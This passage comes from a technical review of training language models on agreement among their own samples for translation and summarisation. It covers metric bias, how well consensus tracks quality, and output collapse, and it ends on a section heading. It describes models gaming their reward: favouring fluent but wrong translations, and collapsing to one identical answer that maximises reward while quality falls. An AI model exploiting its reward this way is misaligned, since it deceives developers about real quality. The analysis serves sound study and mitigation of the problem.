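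In both studies, the evidence of improvement comes mainly from automatic measures other than the one used as the reward. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tested whether evaluating with a different measure is a sufficient precaution. They generated 128 translations of each sentence with Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and chose among them using MBR decoding with many different measures.

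Selecting translations by BLEURT raised the average BLEURT score over 14 language pairs from 77.3, with greedy decoding, to 82.3. COMET rose from 85.2 to 85.5 and MetricX also improved, but the average BLEU score fell from 26.4 to 21.0. Translations selected by one neural measure trained on human ratings tended to score well on the others, but not on measures of word overlap. A reference translation is only one way to render a sentence, so the fall in BLEU does not by itself prove that the translations got worse.

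Human raters checked some of the measures by marking errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs. Selecting translations with a single neural measure did not generally improve on greedy decoding, and in some cases the raters found the results significantly worse even though other neural measures had scored them higher. Fluency often improved, but accuracy fell for most language pairs.

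In one Chinese example, a customer asks whether an order has shipped, and the seller replies that it has not and will ship in the afternoon. MBR decoding with MetricX chose a translation in which the item is out of stock. The rater marked this as a serious error of meaning, but the translation scored better on MetricX than the accurate greedy one. Kovacs and colleagues suspect that such choices arise partly because the measure, like the consensus score, compares candidates only with one another and ignores the source.

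These results call for the most caution with C-GRPO's translations, because BLEURT supplied the training reward and COMET was used to score them. Ichihara and colleagues report no word-overlap measure for these translations, although the ones selected using BLEURT with Gemini scored badly on that kind of measure. The bias also favours C-GRPO over self-judging, whose reward did not come from a measure related to COMET.

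Exploiting the measure probably does not account for the whole gain over the untrained models. Choosing among Gemini's translations by BLEURT raised its COMET score by only 0.3 points out of 100, while C-GRPO's gain is about 10 points. Training can exploit a measure further than selection from a fixed set of samples can, but the untrained Llama and Mistral models were also much worse translators than Gemini, so they had more room for real improvement. Earlier human evaluations found that MBR decoding improved translations. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that those gains were mostly in fluency, which recent large models no longer lack. Small models may still benefit from MBR decoding.

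Semantic voting is less exposed to this problem. SimCSE was trained on sentence pairs rather than translation ratings, and semantic voting raised BLEU as well as n-MQM in nearly every translation test. YiSi also compares embeddings, but of words rather than whole texts. In the Gemini experiment, selecting outputs with YiSi changed most other scores only slightly, though raters did not assess those outputs.

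Combining measures may reduce the bias. Kovacs and colleagues ranked the candidates separately with several measures and chose the one with the best average rank, and human raters significantly preferred the results to those of greedy decoding. A training reward could also average a sample's ranks under several measures, such as sentence embeddings, BLEURT and word overlap, but neither of the two main studies tried this.

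Neither study reports systematic human ratings. Ichihara and colleagues inspected individual translations and published one success and one failure. In the failure, the English phrase "3 minutes to go..." became a Japanese sentence about something that finishes in three minutes, which is close in wording but wrong in meaning. A brief search in October 2026 found no independent replication of either study and no test of the methods on much larger models.

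## How well agreement tracks quality

Training on agreement improves a model only if the samples that agree most with the others also tend to be better. Jiang and colleagues measured this directly for translation into English. They ranked samples by consensus score and again by MetricX, the trained scorer behind n-MQM, and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. If the rankings put $C$ pairs of samples in the same order and $D$ pairs in opposite orders, then

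$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}.$$

Kendall's $\tau$ is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. If there are no ties, the two rankings put a share $(1 + \tau)/2$ of the pairs in the same order.

| Source language | Qwen-7B, tau | Qwen-7B, pairs in the same order | Llama-8B, tau | Llama-8B, pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.18 | 59% | 0.23 | 62% |
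| French | 0.21 | 61% | 0.24 | 62% |
| Russian | 0.10 | 55% | 0.18 | 59% |
| Spanish | 0.18 | 59% | 0.24 | 62% |

Random rankings gave tau values between 0.003 and 0.016, so the consensus score carries a little information about quality. Among the 2,016 pairs formed by 64 samples, a tau of 0.24 means about 1,250 are in the right order and 766 in the wrong one.

MetricX measures quality imperfectly. The consensus score's correlation with real quality is somewhat higher than these figures if its errors are unrelated to MetricX's, but lower if both reward smooth, ordinary wording over accuracy.

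A more accurate ranking did not bring a larger gain. Llama-8B from Spanish had the highest of the eight correlations, but its n-MQM was 20.45 both before and after training, while Qwen-7B improved in every language despite its lower correlations. One reason may be that tau measures only the order of the samples, not how far apart they are in quality. If a model's samples are all about equally good, even a perfect ranking can do little to improve the model.

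### The best and worst samples

Semantic voting trains on the samples with the highest and lowest scores, and a large difference in score is more likely than a small one to reflect a real difference in quality. Suppose that score and quality follow a joint normal distribution (a two-dimensional bell curve). Two random samples then differ in score by 1.1 standard deviations on average, while the highest and lowest of 64 differ by about 4.7. The highest-scoring sample would be better than the lowest-scoring one about 70 percent of the time with a tau of 0.10, and about 90 percent of the time with a tau of 0.24.

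These estimates are probably optimistic. The clustering filter removes the most unusual samples before the vote, which narrows the range of scores. The link between score and quality may also weaken among the highest-scoring samples, which differ mainly in wording. The experiment with reversed pairs confirms that the order of the selected pairs carries information, but Jiang and colleagues do not report how often that order is correct, or any rank correlation for summaries.

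Comparing the sample that MBR decoding selects with the model's ordinary output provides an indirect check. Ichihara and colleagues found that the sample with the most agreement scored clearly higher than the ordinary output on COMET for translation but, for Llama, barely higher on ROUGE-Lsum for summarisation. This contrast is only suggestive, because the two metrics differ and COMET tends to favour translations selected with BLEURT.

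Ichihara and colleagues also prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the average C-GRPO update points in the direction that raises expected agreement. The proof does not cover quality, and whether quality also rises depends largely on the kind of errors the model makes.

### Errors that vary and errors that recur

Comparing samples helps when mistakes differ from one sample to the next. Suppose a model translates a word correctly in 40 percent of its samples and makes each of six different mistakes in 10 percent. Among 64 samples, the correct word appears about 26 times and each mistake about six times, so the correct word is almost always the most common.

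Now suppose that the other 60 percent all contain the same mistake. For an odd number of samples $n$, the correct word gets a majority with probability

$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, 0.4^k\, 0.6^{\,n-k}.$$

Voting is right 35 percent of the time with 3 samples, 32 percent with 5 and only about 5 percent with 65. A single random sample would have been right 40 percent of the time, so voting lowers accuracy here, and adding samples lowers it further.

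If every sample contains the same error, training on agreement leaves the error in place, because no sample contains a correct version that the consensus score could rank below it. Training does damage when the error appears in, say, 60 or 70 percent of the samples and the correct version appears in others but scores lower.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that appear in every sample. They tested nine models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on short science and trivia questions. For each question they compared the greedy answer with 15 random samples and looked for cases in which all 16 gave the same wrong answer, possibly in different words. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many, or slightly more, that recurred in every sample.

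Different models seldom share these errors. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions to which Qwen2.5-14B consistently gave a wrong answer. Adding samples from a second model to the pool might therefore expose some recurring errors in translations and summaries, but neither of the two main studies tried this.

Training with exact-match voting can lower accuracy when it rewards a popular mistake. Liao and colleagues tested TTRL on puzzles with two characters, each of whom either always tells the truth or always lies, and accuracy fell from 52.1 to 48.6 percent. But on mathematics, TTRL raised accuracy in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The number of possible answers may explain part of the difference. Each puzzle has only four, so wrong answers often coincide, whereas the answer to an AIME problem can be any whole number from 0 to 999.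 An ambiguous word with two plausible translations is more like the puzzle, because it also has few possible answers.

Outside evidence can correct a wrong majority. When Liao and colleagues gave extra votes to puzzle answers that a logic program had confirmed, accuracy rose to 78.5 percent. For mathematics, they used a small model that turned each solution into code and ran it. This check was right for only 73.2 percent of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's solutions, yet the extra votes raised that model's accuracy on AIME 2024 to 20.8 percent, compared with 15.8 percent under ordinary TTRL. A fallible check can help if it catches some of the errors that the samples share. A translation can't be run as code to test whether it is right, but quality estimation does at least use the source text.

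### Agreement as an error detector

Researchers also use agreement to detect errors, often called hallucinations, in finished outputs. SelfCheckGPT, from 2023, checks an output against further samples for the same prompt. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024, groups samples by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups. It is 0 when all the samples mean the same thing and highest when each means something different. A high value suggests that the answer is unreliable.

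Tan and colleagues compared semantic entropy with other detectors. The table gives the range over four models and two datasets. Each figure is the probability that a detector gives a random wrong answer a higher error score than a random correct one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Detector | Errors that vary | Errors that recur in every sample |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
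| Probability of the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier trained on the model's hidden states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same, with a second model's hidden states added | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy failed on recurring errors largely because Tan and colleagues defined these as errors on which the samples agreed, which left almost no disagreement to measure. Asking the model, which is a form of self-judging, did worse than semantic entropy on varying errors in all eight comparisons but better on recurring errors in seven of them. Self-judging was erratic as a training reward, but it may detect some mistakes that agreement cannot.

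In *CoCoA*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) tested such signals on XSum summaries and translations into English produced by three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used the prediction-rejection ratio, which *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024) explains in detail. To compute it, one discards outputs one by one, starting with those the signal rates least reliable, and tracks the average quality of the rest. The ratio is 0 if this works no better than discarding at random and 1 if it works as well as discarding the worst outputs first.

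| Signal | Translation | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement among all the samples | 0.34–0.43 | 0.18–0.21 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.47–0.64 | 0.19–0.45 |
| Perplexity | 0.56–0.69 | 0.28–0.46 |
| Perplexity combined with disagreement | 0.62–0.75 | 0.31–0.45 |

Perplexity is low when the model gave the output's tokens high probability. The last row shows perplexity multiplied by one minus the output's average similarity to the samples, which is essentially the consensus score reversed. This combination improved on perplexity alone by 0.05 to 0.06 for all three models in translation. For summaries, the change ranged from −0.01 to +0.04. Agreement alone also predicted quality about half as well for summaries as for translations. The quality measures may contribute to this gap, since summaries are hard to score automatically.

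These results are only partly relevant to training. They come from comparing outputs for different inputs, so a signal can do well just by tracking how difficult each input is. DPO and GRPO compare samples for the same input, so difficulty does not vary. A signal that predicts quality well can also be a poor reward. Mean token entropy predicted quality better than average agreement for all three models and both tasks, yet entropy minimisation ruined some of the models that Jiang and colleagues trained.

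The ranking of the signals also depends on the experiment. In the LM-Polygraph tests, which used two other models, methods based on agreement did best on XSum, while most methods based on token probabilities did about as well as random discarding or worse.

In those tests, the definition of agreement also made a large difference for longer texts. Across all the datasets combined, for outputs of 211 to 1,000 characters, the ratio was 0.63 when two texts counted as similar if one implied the other, but only 0.20 when they counted as similar if they did not contradict each other. This is probably because texts can report entirely different facts without contradicting each other, as summaries of the same article often do.

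### What a consensus summary contains

A simple model of summarisation makes this clearer. Treat a summary as a list of facts it includes or leaves out, and let the similarity of two summaries be the number of facts on which they make the same decision. Let $p_k$ be the share of samples that include fact $k$, and let $x_k$ be 1 if the summary under consideration includes it and 0 if not. The summary's average similarity to the samples is

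$$\sum_k \left[x_k\, p_k + (1 - x_k)(1 - p_k)\right].$$

Including fact $k$ contributes $p_k$ and leaving it out contributes $1 - p_k$, so including it changes the score by $2p_k - 1$. This is positive only if more than half the samples include the fact. The highest-scoring summary therefore contains exactly the facts that appear in more than half the samples. Which facts tend to occur together doesn't matter, because the average is a sum over separate facts.

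The following example, about an article on a drug trial, is invented.

| Statement | In the article? | Share of samples | Effect of inclusion on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug lowered blood pressure. | Yes | 0.90 | +0.8 |
| The trial had 400 patients. | Yes | 0.80 | +0.6 |
| The maker will seek approval this year. | No | 0.55 | +0.1 |
| The effect was stronger in older patients. | Yes | 0.40 | −0.2 |
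| Three patients suffered liver failure. | Yes | 0.10 | −0.8 |

The best-scoring summary contains the first three statements and scores 3.75 out of 5. It includes the claim about approval, which the model made up, and omits the liver failure. A summary with all four true statements and nothing made up scores 2.65. If the statements occurred independently, about 21 percent of the samples would contain the best-scoring combination and about 1 percent would contain the fully accurate one.

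The same arithmetic explains why rewarding agreement often removes made-up claims. If the model had made up ten different claims and put each in 5 percent of the samples, including any one of them would lower a summary's score by 0.9 points. But a true statement that appears in 5 percent of the samples would lower it by the same amount, because the score depends on how often a statement occurs, whether or not the article supports it.

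Cosine similarity sets a lower bar for inclusion. Represent each summary as a vector with a 1 for every fact it includes and a 0 for every other fact. The cosine similarity of two summaries is then the number of facts they have in common, divided by the square root of the product of their fact counts. If all the samples contain equally many facts, a summary with $n$ facts gets a score proportional to

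$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \sum_{k\ \text{included}} p_k.$$

The first three statements give a score of 2.25/√3, or about 1.30. Adding the effect on older patients raises it to 2.65/√4, or about 1.33, although only 40 percent of the samples mention that effect. Then adding the liver failure lowers the score to 2.75/√5, or about 1.23. As a rule of thumb, another fact raises the score if its frequency is at least half the average frequency of the facts already in the summary. The invented claim is well above this threshold, and the liver failure is below it.

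Real embeddings don't represent each fact separately and may barely register some facts, so the example shows a tendency but can't predict actual scores. Length limits strengthen this tendency. If every summary has room for exactly three facts, both measures favour the three most frequent ones. Voting on each claim separately would not by itself get the liver failure included, because it would still receive only a tenth of the votes.

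Translation leaves much less room than summarisation for choosing which facts to include. If an article mentions liver failure, a complete translation must mention it too. Correct translations therefore differ mainly in wording, and disagreement about content often indicates a mistake or an unclear source. Two good summaries, however, may disagree because they select different facts. The most common selection may well be sensible for ordinary news, but in medical or legal texts, an exception that few summaries mention can matter more than the main finding.

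### Idioms and ambiguous sentences

Agreement can also mislead in translation, especially with idioms. "Ich verstehe nur Bahnhof" literally means "I only understand train station", but German speakers use it to say that something makes no sense to them. Good translations vary widely, from "It's all Greek to me" to "I haven't a clue what this is about", while the wrong, literal ones are nearly identical. Voting works in arithmetic because wrong answers vary more than correct ones, and here the reverse is true.

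As a result, the literal translation can win even with a minority of the samples. Suppose that two literal translations have a similarity of 0.95, two good ones 0.60, and a literal and a good one 0.30 (all invented values). With 26 literal and 38 good translations, each literal one scores

$$\frac{25 \times 0.95 + 38 \times 0.30}{64} \approx 0.55,$$

and each good one scores

$$\frac{37 \times 0.60 + 26 \times 0.30}{64} \approx 0.47.$$

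With these similarities, the literal translation scores higher than the good ones once 21 of the 64 samples contain it. The clustering filter could make this worse by keeping the compact literal group and treating the scattered good translations as noise. A better embedding model would help if it placed the good translations of the idiom closer together.

When a sentence is ambiguous, as with the word "Bank", training usually favours the more common reading, even if the context supports the other. "Sie kommen morgen" can mean "They are coming tomorrow" or, in polite address, "You are coming tomorrow". When the context doesn't show which is meant, both translations are acceptable, but training still favours the more common one.

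Kovacs and colleagues found translations that were smoother but less accurate. A developer who only skims the outputs could easily mistake these for an improvement, because fluent wording can hide errors in meaning.

### Checking the score before training

The available correlations cover two models and one translation direction, so developers have good reason to test the score on their own texts. This takes a few hours of a qualified person's time and no reference translations or summaries. For DPO, the test could go as follows.

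1. Select about 200 inputs at random from the training texts. Generate samples with the planned settings and score them, including any clustering filter.
2. For each input, show the rater the source and the two outputs that would form the training pair, in random order and without their scores. The rater picks the better one or declares a tie, and marks serious errors of meaning. For translations, the rater needs to know both languages.
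3. Count how often the rater prefers the output with the higher score. With 200 pairs and no ties, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so a result of 62 percent is distinguishable from chance and one of 55 percent is not.
4. Test a few simple rules on the same pairs, such as always preferring the shorter output. If one of them matches the rater's choices equally well, the consensus score may be adding little.
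5. Read the pairs in which the score favoured the worse output, and look for a pattern such as wrong numbers, lost negations or literal idioms.

The last step matters because different ranking errors have different effects. If 60 of 100 pairs are in the right order and the other 40 are wrong for unrelated reasons, the errors' effects on the model partly cancel out. But if most of the 40 favour literal translations of idioms, the model learns to translate idioms literally, even though the overall result looks acceptable. The developer could then leave sentences with idioms out of the training set or choose a different similarity measure.

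GRPO uses every sample, so the rater should compare random pairs. A result near 60 percent would match the published correlations. Having the rater grade the highest-scoring sample and a random one for each input is also useful, because the average difference between the two grades shows how much quality there is to gain, which a rank correlation does not.

Summaries need an additional check. For perhaps 20 articles, the rater lists the facts a good summary should contain, then counts how many of the samples include each one. The rater also notes every claim the article does not support. If more than half the samples contain the same unsupported claim, or only a few include an essential fact, training will probably make the summaries worse in that respect.

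Ratings of 200 pairs will miss rare errors, and a rater who sees only two outputs may overlook a mistake that both contain. Samples from an unrelated model can help find more of these errors. If the two models' top-scoring outputs for the same input differ in meaning, at least one is likely to be wrong or incomplete, so the developer can send such inputs to the rater first. These results apply to the model before training, so the developer should repeat the test on samples from the trained model before using those samples for another round.

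## How training on agreement narrows the outputs

If training keeps drawing new samples, the pool behind a consensus score changes with the model, unlike a human reference, which stays fixed. When GRPO makes one wording of a translation more common, later samples with that wording have more close matches in their group and score higher than they would have at the start. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, call such rewards self-referential.

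### The highest possible reward

Let $\pi$ be the probabilities the model gives to all possible outputs for one input. The average reward is then the expected similarity of two independent samples:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y,\, y' \sim \pi}\,[f(y, y')].$$

The cosine similarity between a text and itself is 1, the highest possible score, so a model that always gives the same output gets the maximum reward, whatever that output is. For the German sentence about 40 buses, it could always answer "The factory delivered 40 buses in March", the version with 14 buses, or "Please find the timetable below." It could even give the timetable sentence for every input. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* makes the same argument about majority voting, where an identical response to every question gets the full reward.

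The maximum is different if the pool stays frozen at the starting model $\pi_0$:

$$J_0(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \pi_0}\,[f(y, y')].$$

If the five translations from the bus example form the frozen pool, a model that always gives the first correct translation earns 0.802 on average, counting the match with its copy in the pool. Always giving the version with 14 buses earns 0.776, and always giving the timetable sentence earns 0.440. The output with the highest reward is the text with the highest average similarity to what the starting model would write, which is that model's MBR output. A frozen pool still favours a single output per input, and that output can be wrong, but the model can no longer raise its reward by changing the texts its output is compared with.

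For semantic voting, Jiang and colleagues draw all their samples from the starting model before training, so the pool stays fixed, whereas the pool in C-GRPO changes during training.

### Two competing meanings

Suppose a sentence has two possible readings and the model's translations all express one or the other. Two translations with the same meaning have a similarity of 1, and two with different meanings have a similarity of 0.6. If a share $p$ of the samples has the correct meaning, a correct sample scores $p + 0.6(1-p)$ on average and a wrong one $(1-p) + 0.6p$. The gap between them is

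$$0.4\,(2p - 1).$$

The gap is positive when more than half the samples have the correct meaning, and it grows as that share increases. In a simple model of training, each update multiplies the odds of the correct meaning, $p/(1-p)$, by the exponential of 5 times the gap.

| | Start | After 1 update | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct share, starting at 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
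| Correct share, starting at 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Average similarity in either case | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Correct share, starting at 0.60, frozen pool | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.83 |

With a moving pool, each update widens the gap that drives the next one. A correct meaning that starts below one half shrinks towards zero at the same accelerating pace, and the average reward rises just as it does when the correct meaning grows. With a frozen pool, the gap stays at 0.08, so the share moves in the same direction but takes about six updates instead of three to reach 0.95.

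When two meanings are equally likely, neither has an advantage, but a few chance updates can make one more likely, and training then amplifies the difference. Standard GRPO makes this worse by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, because a slight difference in meaning between two translations can then affect training as strongly as a contradiction.

### What a rising reward means

With cosine similarity, the average reward can be read directly as a measure of how alike the samples are. The mean vector $m$ of a group of embeddings, which also determines the ranking, has a squared length of

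$$\|m\|^2 = \frac{1}{N^2} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} e_j \cdot e_k,$$

which is the average similarity over all pairs, including each sample's comparison with itself. The average squared distance of the samples from $m$ equals $1 - \|m\|^2$. For the three invented "Facepalm" vectors, the average similarity is 0.609 and the average squared distance is 0.391.

A rise in reward from 0.81 to 0.96 therefore means only that the average squared distance fell from 0.19 to 0.04. The samples may have become more alike because mistakes disappeared, because good alternatives disappeared, or because one mistake replaced everything else. This identity does not hold exactly for BLEURT, but the same caution applies. In supervised training, a rising reward at least means that the outputs are getting closer to something a person wrote.

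### Spread before and after training

Jiang and colleagues measured how semantic voting changed the variety of Qwen-7B's outputs. They measured variety of meaning by the root mean square distance of the output embeddings from their mean, and variety of vocabulary by the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words.

| Texts | Spread of embeddings, before | After | Change | Type-token ratio, before | After |
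|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 22.38 | 17.82 | −20% | 86.36 | 86.08 |
| French | 22.76 | 17.91 | −21% | 86.17 | 86.09 |
| Russian | 24.41 | 21.16 | −13% | 86.01 | 85.85 |
| Spanish | 22.03 | 17.40 | −21% | 86.04 | 85.78 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 33.20 | 29.66 | −11% | 79.61 | 78.16 |
| PubMed | 32.60 | 27.26 | −16% | 86.86 | 85.56 |

After training on pairs from a single round of sampling, the outputs varied less in meaning on all six sets. The ratio of distinct words to total words hardly changed, but that is weak evidence that the wording stayed varied. A ratio near 86 percent is plausible only if it was calculated within each short output, because 64 translations of one sentence would repeat most of their words. If it was calculated that way, it would stay at 86 percent even if all 64 outputs were identical.

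*REI* (2026) reports similar narrowing in models trained to generate ideas, where GRPO concentrated the outputs on the most common families of methods while word-level variety held up. The reward came from a verifier, so agreement is not the only reward that can narrow a model's outputs.

A smaller spread is not necessarily a loss. Qwen-7B's n-MQM rose in all four languages, and part of the narrowing may come from fewer fragments, untranslated sentences and other failures, which lie far from the other outputs. Measuring the spread among acceptable outputs alone would separate the removal of errors from the loss of good alternatives, but the published figures do not separate them.

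Ichihara and colleagues measured how much translations varied during C-GRPO training. They had Llama translate 32 English sentences into Japanese, several times each, at successive checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from step 1,000 to step 8,176. They then scored the translations against the references with BLEURT and COMET. The average score rose while the variance fell, mostly between steps 1,000 and 4,000. Later samples also grew more similar to the best translations from earlier checkpoints, as judged against the references.

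This is good evidence that C-GRPO moved the model towards better translations in this case. But the result comes from the combination of model and language where C-GRPO improved most, and the variance is in quality scores, not meanings. Translations with different mistakes can have the same COMET score, and equally good paraphrases can have different scores. For 16 XSum articles, the variance fell less, and ROUGE-Lsum was higher but BLEURT slightly lower.

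### The theorem behind C-GRPO

Ichihara and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for their method. They define the objective as the expected similarity of an output to what the model would write,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\,[u(y)],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $u(y)$ is the exact average similarity of $y$ to the model's outputs. Their first theorem states that the average C-GRPO update equals a positive number times the gradient of $\mathcal{L}$, the direction in which $\mathcal{L}$ rises fastest.

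The proof treats a whole text as one action, assumes that all samples have the same length, and replaces the score from a finite group with the exact average $u$. It also assumes that dividing by the standard deviation does not change the average direction, which Dr. GRPO does not need. The key step splits the group average that GRPO subtracts into a sample's own share and the other samples' rewards. Subtracting the other samples' rewards does not change the expected direction if they do not depend on that sample.

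In actual C-GRPO, each sample's reward depends on the rest of the group, because the samples are scored against each other. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) analyse such cases in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*. If the similarity measure gives the same result in either order, GRPO still moves in the direction that raises expected similarity, provided the group has more than two samples. With only two, both get the same score and GRPO learns nothing. If the order matters, the update contains an extra component that is not the gradient of any objective. This applies to C-GRPO because BLEURT treats the candidate and the reference differently, but the component will be small if swapping the texts changes the score little.

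By the second theorem, the average squared size of the gradient shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of steps, so four times as many steps halve the bound. A small gradient means the objective has levelled off, which can happen in several places. In the example with two meanings, the gradient is zero when the correct share is 0, one half or 1. Neither theorem concerns quality, so a model that always gives the wrong meaning satisfies both.

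### Collapse in mathematics

Accuracy can collapse when training with exact-match voting runs longer. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on its own majority answers to 17,398 competition problems. Its accuracy on other problems at first rose about as fast as it did with true answers, but it peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply. As accuracy fell, the reward and the distance between the model's probabilities and those of the starting model both jumped. After the collapse, the model produced nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question.

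*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that every model it tested with such rewards, except Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, failed under prolonged training. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on the majority vote drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether that answer is right or wrong. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), it is still an open question when training without labels works.

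Neither of the two main studies of translation and summarisation reports a collapse of this kind, but their runs may have been too short to show one. C-GRPO's settings suggest that each step used one group, made up of 32 samples for a single sentence, so 8,176 steps would cover 8,176 groups. The mathematics run used 16 problems per step, so it had processed about 8,000 groups by step 500, when its accuracy was near its peak. The models, learning rates and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but a good result at the end of one C-GRPO run does not show that a run five times as long would avoid collapse.

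### When narrowing matters

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the loss of diversity and connect it to model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on their own outputs gradually lose variety and then ability. They consider it unlikely to be a serious problem, because developers rarely train a model on its own outputs over several rounds. For more variety, they recommend raising the sampling temperature.

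The first point is reasonable for semantic voting as they mainly use it, with a single round of sampling. It is not reasonable for GRPO, because a C-GRPO run consists of thousands of small rounds of self-training, and the GRPO version of semantic voting has the same structure.

A higher temperature can restore variety only where some probability remains. If training has raised one meaning's share to 0.95 and a single token decides between the two, a temperature of 2 lowers that share to about 0.81. If training has raised it to 0.999, the same temperature produces the other meaning in only about 3 percent of samples. A higher temperature also makes mistakes more likely everywhere else. Suppose a sentence has 20 tokens and the model chooses each between a right option with probability 0.98 and a wrong one with probability 0.02. At a temperature of 1, 67 percent of sentences contain no mistake,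 but at a temperature of 2 only 7 percent do. Jiang and colleagues' tests also favoured temperatures below 1.0.

Someone who wants one translation per sentence may not notice the loss of variety, since greedy decoding would usually have produced the majority meaning anyway. The loss matters to someone who wants several different drafts, plans another round of training, or treats disagreement among samples as a warning of possible errors. Training on agreement makes samples agree even where the model is wrong, so a method such as semantic entropy may miss errors it would have detected before.

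### Remedies and their costs

Freezing the pool is the most direct remedy. A developer samples the starting model once, stores the mean embedding for each input, and rewards new samples for their similarity to it. This makes each reward independent of the rest of the group, as the proof for C-GRPO requires. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, majority answers from the starting model kept training stable and gave comparable accuracy. However, a frozen pool cannot improve with the model, so its errors keep influencing the reward. Refreshing the pool occasionally would let it improve, but each refresh brings back some of the feedback.

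A penalty for drift from the starting model, which C-GRPO leaves out, would limit the narrowing. With a penalty of weight $\beta$ and a fixed reward $r$, the best distribution is proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, so alternatives keep some probability. In the two-meaning example, a weight of 0.1 with a frozen pool would raise the correct share from 0.60 to 0.77 and hold it there. With a moving pool, the same weight would let the share reach 0.99, because the reward gap grows with the share. Raising the weight to 0.4 would stop the share at 0.68 with a moving pool, but a penalty that strong also restricts useful changes. The mathematics run that collapsed used a weight of 0.001, which was evidently too weak.

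Early stopping ends training before quality falls, without changing the reward. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* recommends using a small validation set with true answers to find the best stopping point. For translations or summaries, this could be a few hundred references or human ratings. Quality estimation needs neither, but it may fail to detect the same errors as the reward. The consensus score can't be used to choose the stopping point, because it can keep rising after quality has started to fall.

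Developers can also reward diversity. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) rewards each output in a small group for how far its embedding is from the group's centre. It switches this reward off when the outputs are too similar, so it could not reverse a complete collapse. Adding the reward to a consensus score from the same embeddings and group would mostly cancel that score, which rewards closeness to the same centre. A more sensible combination would reward agreement in meaning and variety in wording, for instance by penalising shared word sequences. This could still encourage odd phrasing, and the developer would have to choose how to weight the two rewards.

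GRPO weakens such a bonus further. A sample that differs from the others also makes the others more different from it, which raises their bonuses, and GRPO subtracts the group's average. Gao and colleagues show that a bonus based on pairs keeps only

$$\frac{K-2}{2(K-1)}$$

of its proper weight in a group of $K$ samples. That is nothing for two samples, a third for four, three sevenths for eight and about 48 percent for 32. If the bonus is symmetric, multiplying it by the inverse of this fraction corrects the expected update, except with two samples. Their alternative, Team-GRPO, rewards each sample for how much it changes the group's average reward, and also works with two.

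One experiment used two samples per question to train a 9-billion-parameter model to reproduce the distribution of people's answers to opinion questions. GRPO made the model concentrate on the most common answer and raised the squared error from 0.20 to 0.49, while Team-GRPO lowered it to 0.08. Team-GRPO is useful for combining a diversity bonus with a frozen pool. Applying it to the consensus score of a moving pool would be a mistake, because it would roughly double the pressure to agree.

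The reward can also come from a separate model. Gorbett and Shirazi reward an output according to the probability that a second, frozen model assigns it. Small models trained this way beat their untrained versions in 52.5 to 71.4 percent of comparisons on general instructions, as judged by two large language models. The second model takes up memory, and the trained model may drift towards the second model's style or most likely outputs. Gorbett and Shirazi observed neither kind of drift but did not test long runs. Most safeguards for majority voting still tie the reward to the model's own answers, according to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026).

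### What to monitor

A developer can set aside about 100 inputs and draw 16 samples for each at every checkpoint, always at the same temperature. The developer can then measure the samples' spread with embeddings and the share of near-duplicates with simple text comparison. The independent score should use the source text or a reference, and not the measure that supplies the reward.

| Change since the start of training | Likely explanation | Response |
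|---|---|---|
| Spread falls and the independent score rises | Training is removing errors, perhaps along with some good alternatives | Continue and read some samples |
| Spread falls and the independent score stays level or drops | The outputs are narrowing without getting better | Stop and return to the best checkpoint |
| Near-duplicates increase sharply | The model is settling on one wording | Lower the learning rate or strengthen the penalty for drift |
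| Outputs become steadily shorter | The model may be leaving out details on which samples disagree | Check for omissions against the source |
| Outputs for different inputs become more alike | The model is paying less attention to the input | Stop at once |

Developers can easily overlook the comparison between outputs for different inputs, because the consensus score compares only samples for the same input. Comparing across inputs would have detected that the mathematics model ended with the same answer to almost every question. Some similarity across inputs is normal, especially in texts on one subject, so the developer should compare each similarity value with the starting model's.

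## Voting on clusters or claims instead of whole texts

Semantic voting and C-GRPO both score a sample by comparing its whole text with the other samples. A developer can also group samples that have the same meaning and reward each sample according to the size of its group. Or they can split the samples into separate claims and reward a sample for containing claims that appear in many of the others.

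### Rewarding the size of a group

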